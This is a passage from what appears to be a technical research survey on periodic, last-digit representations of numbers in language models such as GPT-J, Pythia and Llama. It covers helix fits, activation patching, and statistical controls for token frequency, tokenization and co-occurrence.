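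It is also unclear how much of this behaviour comes from the extra training, because Zhou and colleagues filtered only models that had it. However, they found similar waves in the layer outputs of GPT-J and Phi-2, which were given only four worked examples in the prompt. Wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten 93% of the time for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose hidden states aren't public. An answer that is off by a multiple of ten has the right last digit, so treating the last digit separately seems common in pretrained models too.

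Forgotten carries, which could also produce errors of ten, don't seem to be the cause in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were ten too small and 27.9% were ten too large. Answers that were ten too small were no more common in problems with a carry than in problems without one.

### What pretrained embeddings contribute

Zhou and colleagues raised GPT-2-small's accuracy on addition from 53.95% to 100% by giving it a frozen, pretrained embedding table, but that table contains much more than the periodic component. The two networks also differed in training, because only the one that started with random embeddings could adjust them. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, so the pretrained table gave the other network a ready-made arrangement of the possible answers as well as of the addends. One could test how much the last digit contributes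 by removing the nine last-digit waves from the pretrained table, freezing it and training again, then comparing the result with that of removing nine random directions.

In the fine-tuning experiment by Fu and colleagues, the ordinary transformer learned addition faster than its Unigram Replace counterpart, which had trained on randomly drawn numbers. The two models had almost the same Fourier spectrum before fine-tuning, so the peaks can't explain the difference. The readable last digits might, but so might other things the first model had learned about numbers from ordinary text. Fu and colleagues say only that better number representations "could imply" better performance, and they report learning curves but no test of how either model adds.

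*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* describes a more direct change to the embeddings. A probe based on sine and cosine waves recovered almost every number in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 but failed for 0, 4, 977 and 999. The researchers adjusted these four embeddings until the probe could read them and left the rest of the model unchanged. On problems involving one of these numbers, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication.

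This suggests that the model does better when a number's embedding follows the same pattern as the others. The paper calls the experiment's scale anecdotal. The adjustment could have improved how the embeddings encode a number's size as well as its last digit. The paper compares its wave probe with one based on binary digits but not with one based on decimal digits. A decimal probe might have found the same four exceptions to the pattern and led to the same adjustment.

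The paper also reports an exception, OLMo 2 32B. Its number embeddings show little of the usual wave pattern, and the wave probe does poorly on them, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, compared with 0.24% for Llama 3 8B. Accurate addition therefore doesn't require a clear wave pattern in the embedding table. The analysis covered only the table, so OLMo's later layers may still build one.

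### The helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 possible problems. As a model of the hidden state for a number a, they used

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), ...]

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which they fitted by linear regression, determines the direction of each component in the hidden state. The formula has nine components, although the sine of period 2 is zero at every integer.

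They tested the fit by activation patching, which replaces part of one run of the model with part of another. For the problem 15 + 93, they first ran the model on a problem with a different first number, such as 40 + 93. Then they replaced the hidden state for 40 with the fitted vector for 15 and measured how much the model's score for the answer 108 rose. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of problems, using only problems that the model could solve.

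The table compares the helix with three other fits: the main directions of variation (PCA), the helix without its straight axis, and a polynomial in a. For each fit, it gives the largest rise in the score at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest rise with the true hidden state. A value above 100% means the fit raised the score more than the true hidden state did.

| Task | Helix | PCA | Circles only | Polynomial |
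|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 74% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% | 88% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 66% | 85% | 62% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 102% | 114% | 90% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 68% | 71% | 65% | 44% |

For addition, the helix comes closer to the true hidden state than any other fit. The polynomial can capture a number's size but not a pattern that repeats every ten integers, so its poor result is good evidence that the model needs the periodic part. In another test, removing the helix directions from the hidden state hurt GPT-J's performance about as much as removing that layer's whole hidden state.

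Two controls make overfitting unlikely. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%, it still beat PCA. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no useful effect. But shuffling all the numbers breaks up the groups that share a last digit, so a code with ten unrelated clusters, one for each last digit, would also fail this control. Keeping each group together and shuffling only the order of the ten digits would test whether their circular order matters.

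The helix could pass the patching test even if the digits were unrelated clusters. Its circles of period 2, 5 and 10 cover five of the nine dimensions of a last-digit code. For equal, perpendicular clusters, the fitted vector for a number ending in 7 would have an overlap of 0.5 with the cluster for 7, compared with 0.9 for the complete code, and at most 0.12 with any other cluster. The patch would still point clearly to the right digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't compare the helix with a fit based on separate decimal digits, which would be the most natural alternative.

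When the helix was limited to one circle, the circle with period 100 worked best for Pythia-6.9B, followed by the last-digit circles with periods 10, 5 and 2, in that order. Over the numbers 0 to 99, a wave of period 100 mostly tracks size, so the model seems to need both the size and the last digit, as GPT-2-XL did.

### Tasks where the helix falls short

PCA beat the helix on three of the six tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the hidden states have structure beyond the helix, and the tasks offer some clues to what it is.

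Multiplying a number by 1.5 requires more than its last digit and rough size. For example, 14 and 24 both end in 4, but 14 × 1.5 = 21 and 24 × 1.5 = 36. The last digit of a × 1.5 depends on the remainder when a is divided by 20, but the helix has no wave of period 20. It represents the tens digit only through a straight line and one slow wave. The model may store the tens digit more precisely than the helix does.

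Dividing by 5 and rounding down requires a sharp step between the last digits 4 and 5, since 14 gives 2 and 15 gives 3. About 12% of the variation in this step is at period 3.33, which the helix leaves out. This share is small, so the omission probably explains only part of the gap.

The last task only requires the model to return the number a. The helix achieves 68% of the full effect on this task and PCA 71%, so both miss much of what the model uses to identify a number. These results suggest that the helix is a simplified description of a richer code, which may also include decimal digits. They don't weaken the case that GPT-J uses periodic information when it adds.

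### How the model combines the two numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, copy information about a and b to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a representation of a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. Just 20 of the 448 heads are enough to produce 83.9% of the heads' combined effect, and 11 of the 28 MLPs are enough to produce 95% of the MLPs' effect.

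Zhou and colleagues found a different division of work in GPT-2-XL, where attention contributed most of the last-digit information. The two results may be compatible, because Zhou and colleagues measured which layers write the last digit into the scores, and an attention layer could pass on a digit that an MLP computed at an earlier position. The models and prompts also differ.

At the last position, a helix for a + b fits the hidden state well. In some layers, patching its nine components has more effect than patching 27 PCA directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined the inputs of 4,587 neurons, about 1% of those in GPT-J's MLPs. These inputs rise and fall with a, b and a + b, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing them with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance that these neurons achieved with their real inputs.

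We would expect all of this if GPT-J adds by rotation, but most of it would also be true if the model looked up the answer. A hidden state that contains the last digit of the answer has a component with period ten in a + b, however the model obtained that digit. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so any waves in the hidden state carry over to it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark say they couldn't isolate the calculation that combines two helices into one. Doing this by rotation requires the products cos(wa)·cos(wb) and sin(wa)·sin(wb), which they offer as a hypothesis. They also point out that small networks trained on modular addition sometimes use a different procedure, the "Pizza" algorithm, so finding circles isn't enough to identify the method a model uses.

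Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence is weakest for Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate model they tested. Patching in the helix for the first addend works well in Llama, but patching in the helix for the sum has less effect than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. They think Llama probably uses a modified method, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design. Feucht and colleagues found decimal waves when Llama-3.1-8B adds to a month, which supports the view that Llama uses a decimal code but does not establish how it adds.

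*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024), which Kantamneni and Tegmark cite, gives a rival account. It attributes arithmetic in language models to many neurons that each apply a rule of thumb, rather than to a single algorithm. For example, one neuron might respond when the answer should end in 8, and another when it should lie between 100 and 120. Together they would leave only 108 and 118, and further neurons could decide between those. The first neuron would have a period of ten in both its input and its effect on the scores, so the two accounts overlap, and the neurons in GPT-J could fit either. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the important neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B respond in patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

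Correcting small errors is a plausible reason for a model to use the last digit, whether it rotates the digit's code or looks it up. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99 almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). But when they added numbers by adding positions on this line, fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 were correct, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% of them right. Small errors in position are enough to turn 57 into 58, and a separate code for the last digit can correct them.

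Changing one circle at a time would help separate the two methods. In a rotation, each circle contributes separately to the score of a candidate answer c, in proportion to cos(w(a + b − c)). If a researcher turned only the period-5 circle of the first addend by one step, that circle's contribution should shift by one integer and the others should stay the same. A lookup table would receive a combination that matches no real digit, and nothing in it would make the scores shift this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark sometimes patched in a helix with fewer circles, but all the circles in a patch came from the same number, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

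## How to control for frequency, tokenization and co-occurrence

A researcher can test most claims about a periodic pattern on an ordinary computer, using the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 and a count of how often each number token occurs in the training text. Testing how a model uses the pattern requires running the model, and answering some questions about the pattern's origin requires training new models.

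### Preparing the numbers

The first step is to check that the tokenizer has exactly one token for every number, either always with a leading space or always without one, and to put the embeddings in numerical order. If the training text isn't public, tokens can be counted in a similar corpus with the same tokenizer. The counts should be of tokens rather than written numbers, because training updates the embeddings token by token.

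The length of the range should be a multiple of every period being compared. For example, the numbers 0 to 989 work for comparing 10 with 9 and 11, since 990 is a multiple of all three. It also helps to repeat the analysis on 100 to 999, where every number has three digits. This removes the jumps in digit count at 10 and 100, along with the very common small numbers. A pattern that disappears in this range probably came from the numbers below 100.

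### Testing the peak against chance

A shuffle test compares the real spectrum with the spectra of the same embeddings in random order. But a full shuffle also destroys the embeddings' trend with number size and spreads that trend's power evenly over all frequencies. If the trend accounts for 90% of the variance, the shuffled spectra are about ten times as high near frequency 1/10 as the real background, so the test would miss a real peak five times as high as its neighbours.

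Shuffling only within each group of ten, such as 340 to 349, keeps the trend and removes the last-digit pattern. The comparison should use the power at each harmonic of ten divided by the average power at nearby frequencies. The harmonic power Φ₁₀ would be misleading because it can fall after shuffling even when there is no peak. For a steady rise from 0 to 999, which has no peak, Φ₁₀ falls from 8,250 in the real order to an average of 82.5 after shuffling within tens.

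The choice of shuffle matters because some shuffles preserve the property the researcher wants to test. *Priors in Time* (2025), a study of how language-model activations change along a text, uses two kinds of artificial comparison data. One puts the positions in random order, as in the full shuffle. The other replaces each similarity between two positions with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. If we did this to the dot products between number embeddings, the spectrum wouldn't change, because the power at each frequency depends only on these averages.

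The test also has to allow for the number of frequencies. A list of 1,000 numbers has 500 distinct frequencies above zero. For a single entry of random noise, the tallest peak will be nearly seven times the average by chance. Summing over many entries shrinks these chance peaks by an amount that depends on how evenly the variance is spread. A simple correction is to record the tallest ratio in each shuffled spectrum and compare the real peak with those maxima. A researcher who chose the harmonics of ten in advance can instead combine them into one measure and test it once, with no correction.

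The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how token vectors develop during training, used 20 shuffles for each test and notes that its p-values therefore could not fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. Testing 500 frequencies separately at an overall level of 5% would take at least 9,999 shuffles, while 999 are plenty with the method of maxima.

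A shuffle within tens rules out chance as the source of the peak. It can't show whether the peak comes from frequency, co-occurrence or arithmetic, because it removes the effects of all three.

### Matched noise

A null model can also keep part of the real structure and replace the rest with noise. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structuring Sparsity* for InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They found a group of directions that responds to curves and measured its response as a curve turned through 360 degrees. The response varied mostly at one cycle per turn, but 18.3% of its variance was at two cycles and 12.0% at three. Some power at these frequencies was inevitable, since a Fourier transform can describe any response as a sum of waves.

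To test how much variance noise alone would give the two waves with more cycles, Fel and colleagues kept the one-cycle wave and replaced everything else with random noise of equal energy. In the same analysis, those two waves then each had 0.04% of the variance. Their shares in the original data were 470 and 314 times as high, so noise can't explain them.

A white-noise null is easy to reject because white noise spreads its energy over all 900 frequencies in the test, while any smooth response that isn't a perfect wave concentrates it in the lowest few. The comparison rules out white noise, but it doesn't show that the network uses each wave separately.

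A comparable null for number embeddings would keep the fitted effects of size and token frequency and replace the remainder with noise. The noise should match the real remainder's correlations between entries and its smooth background spectrum. A peak that exceeds this null is not fully explained by the fitted effects, but it could still come from a frequency effect that the fit missed.

### Removing the effect of token frequency

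The first control compares the spectrum of the embeddings with the spectrum of log token frequency, calculated for the same numbers in the same order. If the embeddings have a clear peak that log frequency lacks, something other than frequency must contribute. If the peaks match, frequency is a plausible source but may not be the only one, because other last-digit patterns can have the same peak heights.

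A more direct method replaces each number's embedding with that of a noun that is about equally common, keeping the order of the numbers. Nouns have no last digit, so any peak at the harmonics of ten must come from frequency. Repeating this with different nouns gives a range of peak heights to compare with those from the number embeddings. Numbers such as 1 and 2 may have to be left out, since few nouns are as common.

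Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, used nouns in a similar way to study how models represent size. He matched 26 numbers with 26 nouns by log probability (rank correlation 0.89). The distances between the nouns' hidden states followed their meanings (correlations of 0.41 to 0.66) much more closely than their frequency ranks (0.04 to 0.17). This makes frequency an unlikely source of the size ordering he found in numbers. He did not look for periodic patterns, and an effect too weak to order 26 nouns could still produce a peak when added up over 1,000 numbers.

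Regression removes frequency from the number embeddings themselves. Fit

e(n) = a + b·log p(n) + c·log(n + 1) + residual,

where p(n) is the token's share of the corpus and a, b and c are vectors, and then calculate the spectrum of the residuals. This rules out a contribution that is proportional to log frequency.

Errors in the frequency counts can leave part of the frequency effect in the data after controlling for it. Suppose the counts come from a substitute corpus, and their logarithms correlate at 0.9 with those of counts from the real training text. If the errors don't depend on the last digit, a simple regression leaves 19% of the frequency pattern's amplitude in the residuals, or 3.6% of its power. A peak originally 100 times as high as the background would still be visible, and it would wrongly appear to be independent of frequency.

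A linear regression on frequency can also miss part of frequency's effect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* argues that training keeps the embeddings of frequent tokens close to an ideal position, so they vary less than those of rare tokens. If so, regression would remove the difference in averages between round and non-round numbers but not the difference in scatter. Scatter alone can't produce a peak, but it could help a nonlinear probe identify round numbers.

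Adding curved terms in log frequency creates the opposite problem. Among numbers of similar size, the multiples of ten are nearly always the most common, so a flexible curve can identify which numbers end in 0. Controlling for frequency then removes everything the embeddings contain about a final 0, including information from context or arithmetic.

### Matching numbers by frequency

Matching controls for frequency without assuming the shape of its effect. Researchers choose a set of numbers for each last digit so that all the sets have similar frequencies, then compare the sets' average embeddings.

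Round numbers are hard to match on frequency. In the British counts of Woodin and colleagues, a plain multiple of ten such as 810 was about 12 times as common as an unround number of similar size. Cacioli counted six million integers in a collection of web pages and found that the frequency of an integer n falls roughly as n to the power −0.773. By that estimate, a number has to be about 25 times smaller to be 12 times as common, so the unround match for 810 would be near 32. Matching on frequency would therefore leave the round numbers much larger than the unround ones.

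Strict matching also reduces the sample. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) matched tokens from different frequency bands by length and kept 703 in each of four bands. It left the rarest band out of the main comparison because that band had only 97 suitable tokens, and including it would have shrunk the other four. In a study of numbers, the multiples of ten are the natural class to leave out, probably along with the other multiples of five.

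### Dropping the multiples of five

Removing the multiples of five leaves 800 numbers with eight different last digits. These digits differ much less in frequency, so a clear difference between their averages is good evidence of a source other than frequency. The control isn't perfect, because their frequencies still differ slightly. A simpler version compares only numbers ending in 3 and 7, which are about equally common.

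The obvious way to calculate the new spectrum is to put zeros in the empty places, but this creates a pattern of period 5. Filling with zeros multiplies the embeddings by a list that is 0 at multiples of five and 1 elsewhere:

m(n) = 4/5 − (1/5) · Σ_k exp(2πikn/5), with k from 1 to 4.

Suppose every embedding were the same vector c. After filling, the power would be 40·‖c‖² at each of the frequencies 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. A plot would still show sharp peaks at periods 5 and 2.5, which a preference for round numbers also favours.

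Subtracting the average embedding first removes these peaks, but the multiplication also copies the trend with size to frequencies right next to 1/5 and 2/5, at one sixteenth of the power that the trend keeps at its own frequencies. The trend is usually much stronger than anything else in the spectrum, so the copies can easily look like peaks.

Closing the gaps doesn't help either. The last digits then repeat every eight places instead of ten, so the peaks move to periods 8, 4, 2.67 and 2.

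Comparing the eight class averages directly, with shuffles within each group of eight as the null, is safer than using the Fourier transform. A researcher can also fit selected waves, such as a circle of period 10, to the remaining numbers by least squares and check how much of the difference between the eight averages they account for. But the heights of the five peaks can no longer all be identified, because eight averages can't determine a constant and nine waves.

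### Dividing the variance among several sources

Variance partitioning tests several explanations together. You predict the distances between all pairs of embeddings from differences in size, differences in log frequency, similarity of context, and whether the last digits are the same. Each predictor's unique share is the drop in explained variance when you leave it out.

Suppose the last digit alone explains 10% of the variance, frequency alone explains 8%, and the two together explain 12%. The last digit's unique share is then 4% and frequency's is 2%. The other 6% is shared, and no calculation on these embeddings can assign it to one or the other. Reporting only the 10% or only the 4% would be misleading.

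The significance test has to shuffle the numbers rather than the individual distances, because the distances aren't independent. Cacioli's 26 numbers give 325 distances, and each number takes part in 25 of them. He used the Mantel test, which reorders the numbers and moves each number's distances with it, and ran 10,000 reorderings.

In his partition, the logarithm of size accounted for 55 to 63% of the variance and the number of digits for 8 to 15%. He also reports no sign of periodic structure beyond the size effect, but he could hardly have found any with his numbers, because 16 of the 26 end in 0, two end in 5, and each of the other last digits occurs only once, in a single-digit number. He had also planned to search for periodic patterns only if the size models fitted poorly, and they never did. If the chosen numbers barely vary in a property, it means little that the property explains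 a small unique share of the variance, or none.

### Controls for a linear probe

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a widely used check on probes. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can only solve it by memorizing words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and it measures how much of the probe's success goes beyond memorization.

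This check is almost uninformative for an embedding table. Each number has only one vector, so numbers in the test set never appear in the training set, and any probe's accuracy on their random labels will be close to chance. The check becomes useful for hidden states, where the same number can occur in many prompts. If 347 appears in both the training and test prompts, the probe can memorize its last digit. Splitting the data by number instead of by prompt prevents this.

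Selectivity has other weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real linguistic tasks because their ideal solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped sharply when the probes used a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the model's vectors as well as on the probe. A model could therefore have low selectivity just because it keeps its words clearly distinct.

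Shuffling labels within groups is more informative for numbers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether probes could predict a model's success from a hidden state, or only from that state's position in the text. It shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position unchanged. All 50 main probes did better than these controls.

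The equivalent control here sorts the numbers into groups of similar frequency and shuffles the last digits within each group. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn that very common numbers tend to end in 0, but nothing more specific. If a group contains only multiples of ten, shuffling changes nothing, so the control can't separate frequency from the last digit in that group.

*Learning to Read Out* uses a related control, a probe that receives only simple facts about each token, such as its frequency, its length in characters and the length of its vector. For numbers, we can calculate the most that frequency could contribute. If it perfectly separated numbers ending in 0, numbers ending in 5, the other even numbers and the other odd numbers, a probe could reach a κ of 33% for the last digit, 25% for the remainder after division by 5 and 100% for even against odd. A high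 κ for the last digit is therefore much better evidence against a frequency explanation than a high κ for even against odd.

Probing for remainders after division by a number that shares no factor with 10, such as 7, tests whether the probe is too flexible. The probes of Fu and colleagues failed for 7 on most pretrained models, so they can't fit just any regular labelling. A probe that succeeds isn't necessarily too flexible, though, since a model such as DeepSeek-V3 may represent these remainders.

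Predicting the remainder after division by 6, like division by 4, needs its own baseline, because knowing only whether a number is even gives a κ of 20%. The probe on GPT-2 reached only 9.6%, although it could tell even numbers from odd ones almost perfectly.

Fu and colleagues average their probe results over 30 runs, from ten-fold cross-validation with three random seeds. These runs reuse the same integers, so the uncertainty of a result depends on the number of integers, not the number of runs. With 1,000 integers, chance alone would move κ for the last digit by about one percentage point in either direction.

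### Leaving out a last digit

A readable last digit may have the form of a circle or of separate clusters. To tell them apart, train a circular probe without one of the digits:

1. Choose a digit, such as 7, and set aside all 100 numbers that end in it.
2. Fit a linear map, with a constant, that sends the other 900 embeddings to their digits' positions on a circle of radius 1.
3. Apply the map to the 100 missing numbers and average the points where they land.
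4. Repeat for each of the ten digits.

If the digits lie on a circle, the map places the missing digit in its gap because the other nine determine the plane and the digit's direction. Fitting the map to nine unrelated clusters gives no information about the direction of the tenth.

In an idealized case where the code treats all digits alike, we can calculate the landing point. Let λ_k be the power of the class averages at frequency k/10, plus a small constant for noise. The missing digit lands along the line through its correct position, at a distance from the centre of

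1 − (10/λ₁) / (1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + ... + 1/λ₉).

For unrelated clusters, all the λ_k are equal and the result is −1/9, so the digit lands just beyond the centre, on the side opposite its gap. For a circle, only λ₁ and λ₉ are large, and the distance is 0.97 with a noise constant of 1/80 of the total power.

A mixed code can nearly pass this test too. With the co-occurrence kernel that gives neighbouring digits half the weight, the circle holds only 45% of the harmonic power, but the missing digit still lands at 0.76 with the same noise constant. The test therefore shows whether the digits have a circular order, but not whether they form a pure circle. The heights of the peaks at the other harmonics help determine that.

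It is best to look at each of the ten digits separately. A digit lands within 18 degrees of its correct angle by chance one time in ten, so one or two successes mean little. The digits 0 and 9 are the most informative, because the middle digits could land in roughly the right places even if the digits lay on a bent line from 0 to 9. But 0 may miss its gap because round numbers are so common, even if the other digits form a circle.

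The other test, a circular probe with scrambled digits, needs an irregular order. If the digits are arranged by counting in threes (0, 3, 6, 9, 2 and so on), the probe fits a wave of period 3.33, which the embeddings may well contain.

### Controls for tokenization

Using only single-token numbers means the model doesn't have to assemble a number from parts. The tokenizer still affects the frequency counts, though, because the token 450 also occurs as the first part of 45000. The restriction also tests little if most of the numbers are already single tokens. In Cacioli's study, 25 of the 26 numbers were single tokens in Llama-3, so his single-token control excluded only one number and changed the fit by only 0.006.

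For longer numbers, researchers can train a second probe that receives only the identity of the last token, and count only the main probe's improvement over it, for example on division by 10,000.

If a pattern appears in models with different tokenizers, it doesn't depend on one way of splitting numbers. But a difference between such models doesn't show that the tokenizer caused it, because they usually also differ in training text, size and design.

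Number words avoid digit tokens, and Levy and Geva's probes worked on many of them. But English number words are still decimal, and "twenty-four" ends in the name of its last digit. German puts the units first, so 24 is "vierundzwanzig", or "four and twenty". A probe at the end of the German word can therefore recover the units digit only if the model has carried it forward from earlier in the word.

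Languages that don't count purely in tens offer a further test. In French, 75 is "soixante-quinze", or "sixty-fifteen", and Basque counts in twenties up to 99. If periodic patterns come from the form of the words, the hidden states for these words should have a component of period 20. If the model converts words into a common decimal code, the usual periods should dominate. Either result would be hard to establish because Basque has only five cycles of twenty below 100 and French clearly follows this pattern only from 60 to 99. Speakers of both languages also write decimal numerals, so a decimal result could still come from the text the model was trained on.

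### Why co-occurrence is harder to remove

Regression can't control for co-occurrence the way it controls for frequency, because a model learns nearly everything about a number from the contexts where it appears. Removing every effect of context would remove most of the number's embedding, including anything the model learned from written sums.

A more limited comparison is to train word2vec on the same text and use the dot products between its number vectors to predict those in the language model. The part they predict could come simply from which pairs of words occur together. The rest needs another explanation, which could be word order or longer contexts rather than arithmetic.

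Passing the tests for a circle doesn't rule out co-occurrence either, since the theory in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* predicts circles from co-occurrence too.

### Changing the model's vectors

Researchers can test whether a model uses the last digit by removing the nine directions along which the class averages differ and measuring how many sums the model then gets wrong.

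The usual control for removing a set of directions is to remove the same number of random ones. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, used a similar control for quantities such as the depth of nested brackets and the approximate size of a number. They replaced each token's position along three directions with the position of a token that had a different value. Probe accuracy fell at least 28 times as much as when they used three random directions. They point out that this shows where the information lies, not whether the model's output depends on it. Testing a claim about arithmetic requires measuring the model's answers.

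Random directions are also a weak control because nine of them in a 4,096-dimensional space hold only about 0.2% of the variance on average, while the directions between class averages may hold far more. A fairer control divides the numbers into ten random groups of 100 and removes the nine directions between the group averages. Another option is to remove directions chosen to hold as much variance as those between the class averages.

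A second control removes nine directions that depend only on token frequency, which are found by fitting the embeddings with nine smooth functions of log frequency. If this lowers accuracy as much as removing the last-digit directions did, the first result may reflect damage to the code for round numbers. The two sets of directions probably overlap, so it helps to repeat the first test, removing only the part of the last-digit directions not shared with the frequency directions.

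After any removal, a new probe trained on what remains is needed, because other directions may contain the same information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information. If the new probe can still read the last digit, unchanged accuracy on sums doesn't show that the model can do without that digit.

Cacioli's patching experiment shows how useful a random control can be. He shifted hidden states along a direction for size while Llama-3-8B-Instruct compared two quantities. At layer 5, the shift had about four times the effect of random shifts. At layer 23, it had only 1.2 times the effect, even though the size ordering was much clearer there. The clarity of the ordering was therefore a poor guide to whether the model used it. Cacioli warns that he fitted his 4,096-dimensional probe to only 26 numbers, so many other directions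 would have fitted equally well. With only ten random directions for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09.

Patching in a helix needs its own control. The experimenter keeps all numbers with the same last digit together but relabels the digits at random, so that 3 takes the place of 8, for example. The experimenter then fits the helix to the relabelled numbers and patches it in again. If the relabelled helix works as well as the original, the circular order of the digits isn't important.

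Even if the digits form a circle, the relabelled helix should still fit partly, because it covers five of the nine last-digit dimensions and so captures 56% of a circle's power on average. A circle should therefore show up as a clear drop in fit from the original helix to the relabelled one, over many random relabellings.

### When retraining is necessary

All these controls use a trained model and can't separate causes that always occur together in its training text. Numbers ending in 0 are more common than their neighbours, appear in more lists of round numbers, and are easier to add. Without uncommon multiples of ten to compare with the common ones, researchers can't use regression or matching to determine which of these features shaped the embeddings.

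Checkpoints saved during training can help a little. *Learning to Read Out* repeated its matched controls at 32 checkpoints of one small model. A peak that appeared long before the last digit became readable would suggest that the two have separate causes. In the transformer of Fu and colleagues, though, both grew smoothly together, so the timing didn't show whether their causes were separate.

To establish where a pattern comes from, a researcher has to change the text and train a new model. Unigram Replace tested frequency this way, and Swap Numbers and Isolate-k tested different parts of the context. Three important tests are still missing: training on text in which all numbers are equally common but keep their usual contexts, on ordinary text with the calculations removed, and on the same text with different tokenizers.

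Training a small model on each altered corpus is feasible. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Fu and colleagues' transformer, with 320 million parameters and 9.4 billion tokens, would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about half a day on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. That is short enough to train each version several times with different random starts, which is worthwhile because small differences in κ can come from the random start. A model with 8 billion parameters and a thousand times as much text would need about 25,000 times as many operations, or more than thirty years on the same processor, for each altered corpus.

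Retraining on altered text rarely isolates one factor. Unigram Replace, for example, also breaks up long numbers. In addition, a source of periodic representations that dominates in a small model may matter less in a large one trained on far more arithmetic.

### Minimum controls for each claim

| Claim | Minimum controls | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The embeddings have a peak at period 2, 5 or 10 | A range that is a multiple of ten; shuffles within tens, with nearby frequencies as background; a correction for the number of frequencies; the spectrum of log token frequency | Where the peak comes from, and whether the last digit is readable |
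| The last digit is readable | Testing on new numbers; a probe on frequency and size alone; a repeat without multiples of five; division by 9 or 11; for long numbers, a probe on the last token alone | Whether the digits form a circle, and whether the model uses them |
| The digits form a circle | Leaving out each digit in turn; scrambled digit orders; the power at the other harmonics | Whether the circle comes from context or arithmetic |
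| The model uses the last digit in arithmetic | Removal of the last-digit directions, compared with random-group and frequency-only directions; a new probe after removal; accuracy on actual sums | Whether the model rotates a circle or looks up the answer |
| The model uses the circular order | All the controls for use in arithmetic, and a helix fitted to relabelled digits | How the model combines the two numbers |
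| The pattern comes from a particular source | Retraining on text without that source, with several random starts | Whether the result holds for larger models |
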